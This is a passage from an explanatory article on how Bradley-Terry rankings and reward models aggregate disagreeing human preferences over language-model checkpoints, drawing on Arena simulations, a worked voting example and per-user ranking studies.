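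To find out whether real rankings have this problem, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users based on Arena votes for 20 leading models. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories and gave each simulated user a randomly altered copy of one of these rankings. A ranking passes their fairness test if no model outside the top k is preferred to all k models inside it by more than 1/k of users. When users' rankings stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed for the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it passed for every k. Two alternative methods passed in every case, but they choose each user's comparisons based on earlier answers, so they can't be applied to existing votes.

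The simulation assumes that people differ from one another in the way prompt categories do, so it may overstate or understate real disagreement. The test is also irrelevant to a company that will release only one checkpoint, because with k = 1 the limit is 100% of users and every choice passes. The test is useful when a company draws up a shortlist or offers several models side by side.

Disagreement can also change which checkpoint comes first. Suppose 60% of people rank three checkpoints A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. B loses to A but wins every vote against C, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. If every pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. *Differential Voting* (2026) describes how the fit follows the majority for a single pair but behaves like a Borda count over many pairs.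 In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Putting B first may be reasonable, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people rank A last.

Reward models can even contradict a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates two groups of voters, again split 60 to 40, who all prefer one particular option to another. A Bradley-Terry reward that had to be a weighted sum of the options' features ranked those two options in the wrong order. This happened more often as the number of votes grew, and every time once there were enough votes. The example was built to produce this failure, which depends on restricting the reward to a few shared features. A leaderboard gives each model its own score, so it can't contradict a unanimous preference if every pair gets the same number of votes and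 the voters are consistent.

It is less clear how much individual Arena users disagree. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked the models separately for 115 active users and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that updates scores after every game, but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry fits. The paper concludes that many users have fundamentally different preferences. But both methods used the same votes, so the choice of method must explain much of the gap. One user's votes, spread over many models, may be too few for a stable Bradley-Terry fit, and noise alone would then push the correlation towards zero.

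A company comparing only two checkpoints can measure disagreement more simply, by having each rater judge many pairs and recording who gave which verdict. Suppose A wins 60% overall and each rater judges 20 prompts. If every rater is 60% likely to choose A, most will choose it between 10 and 14 times. If the raters form two camps, many will choose A nearly every time and others hardly ever. In that case, the company could release A as the default and offer B's style as a setting.
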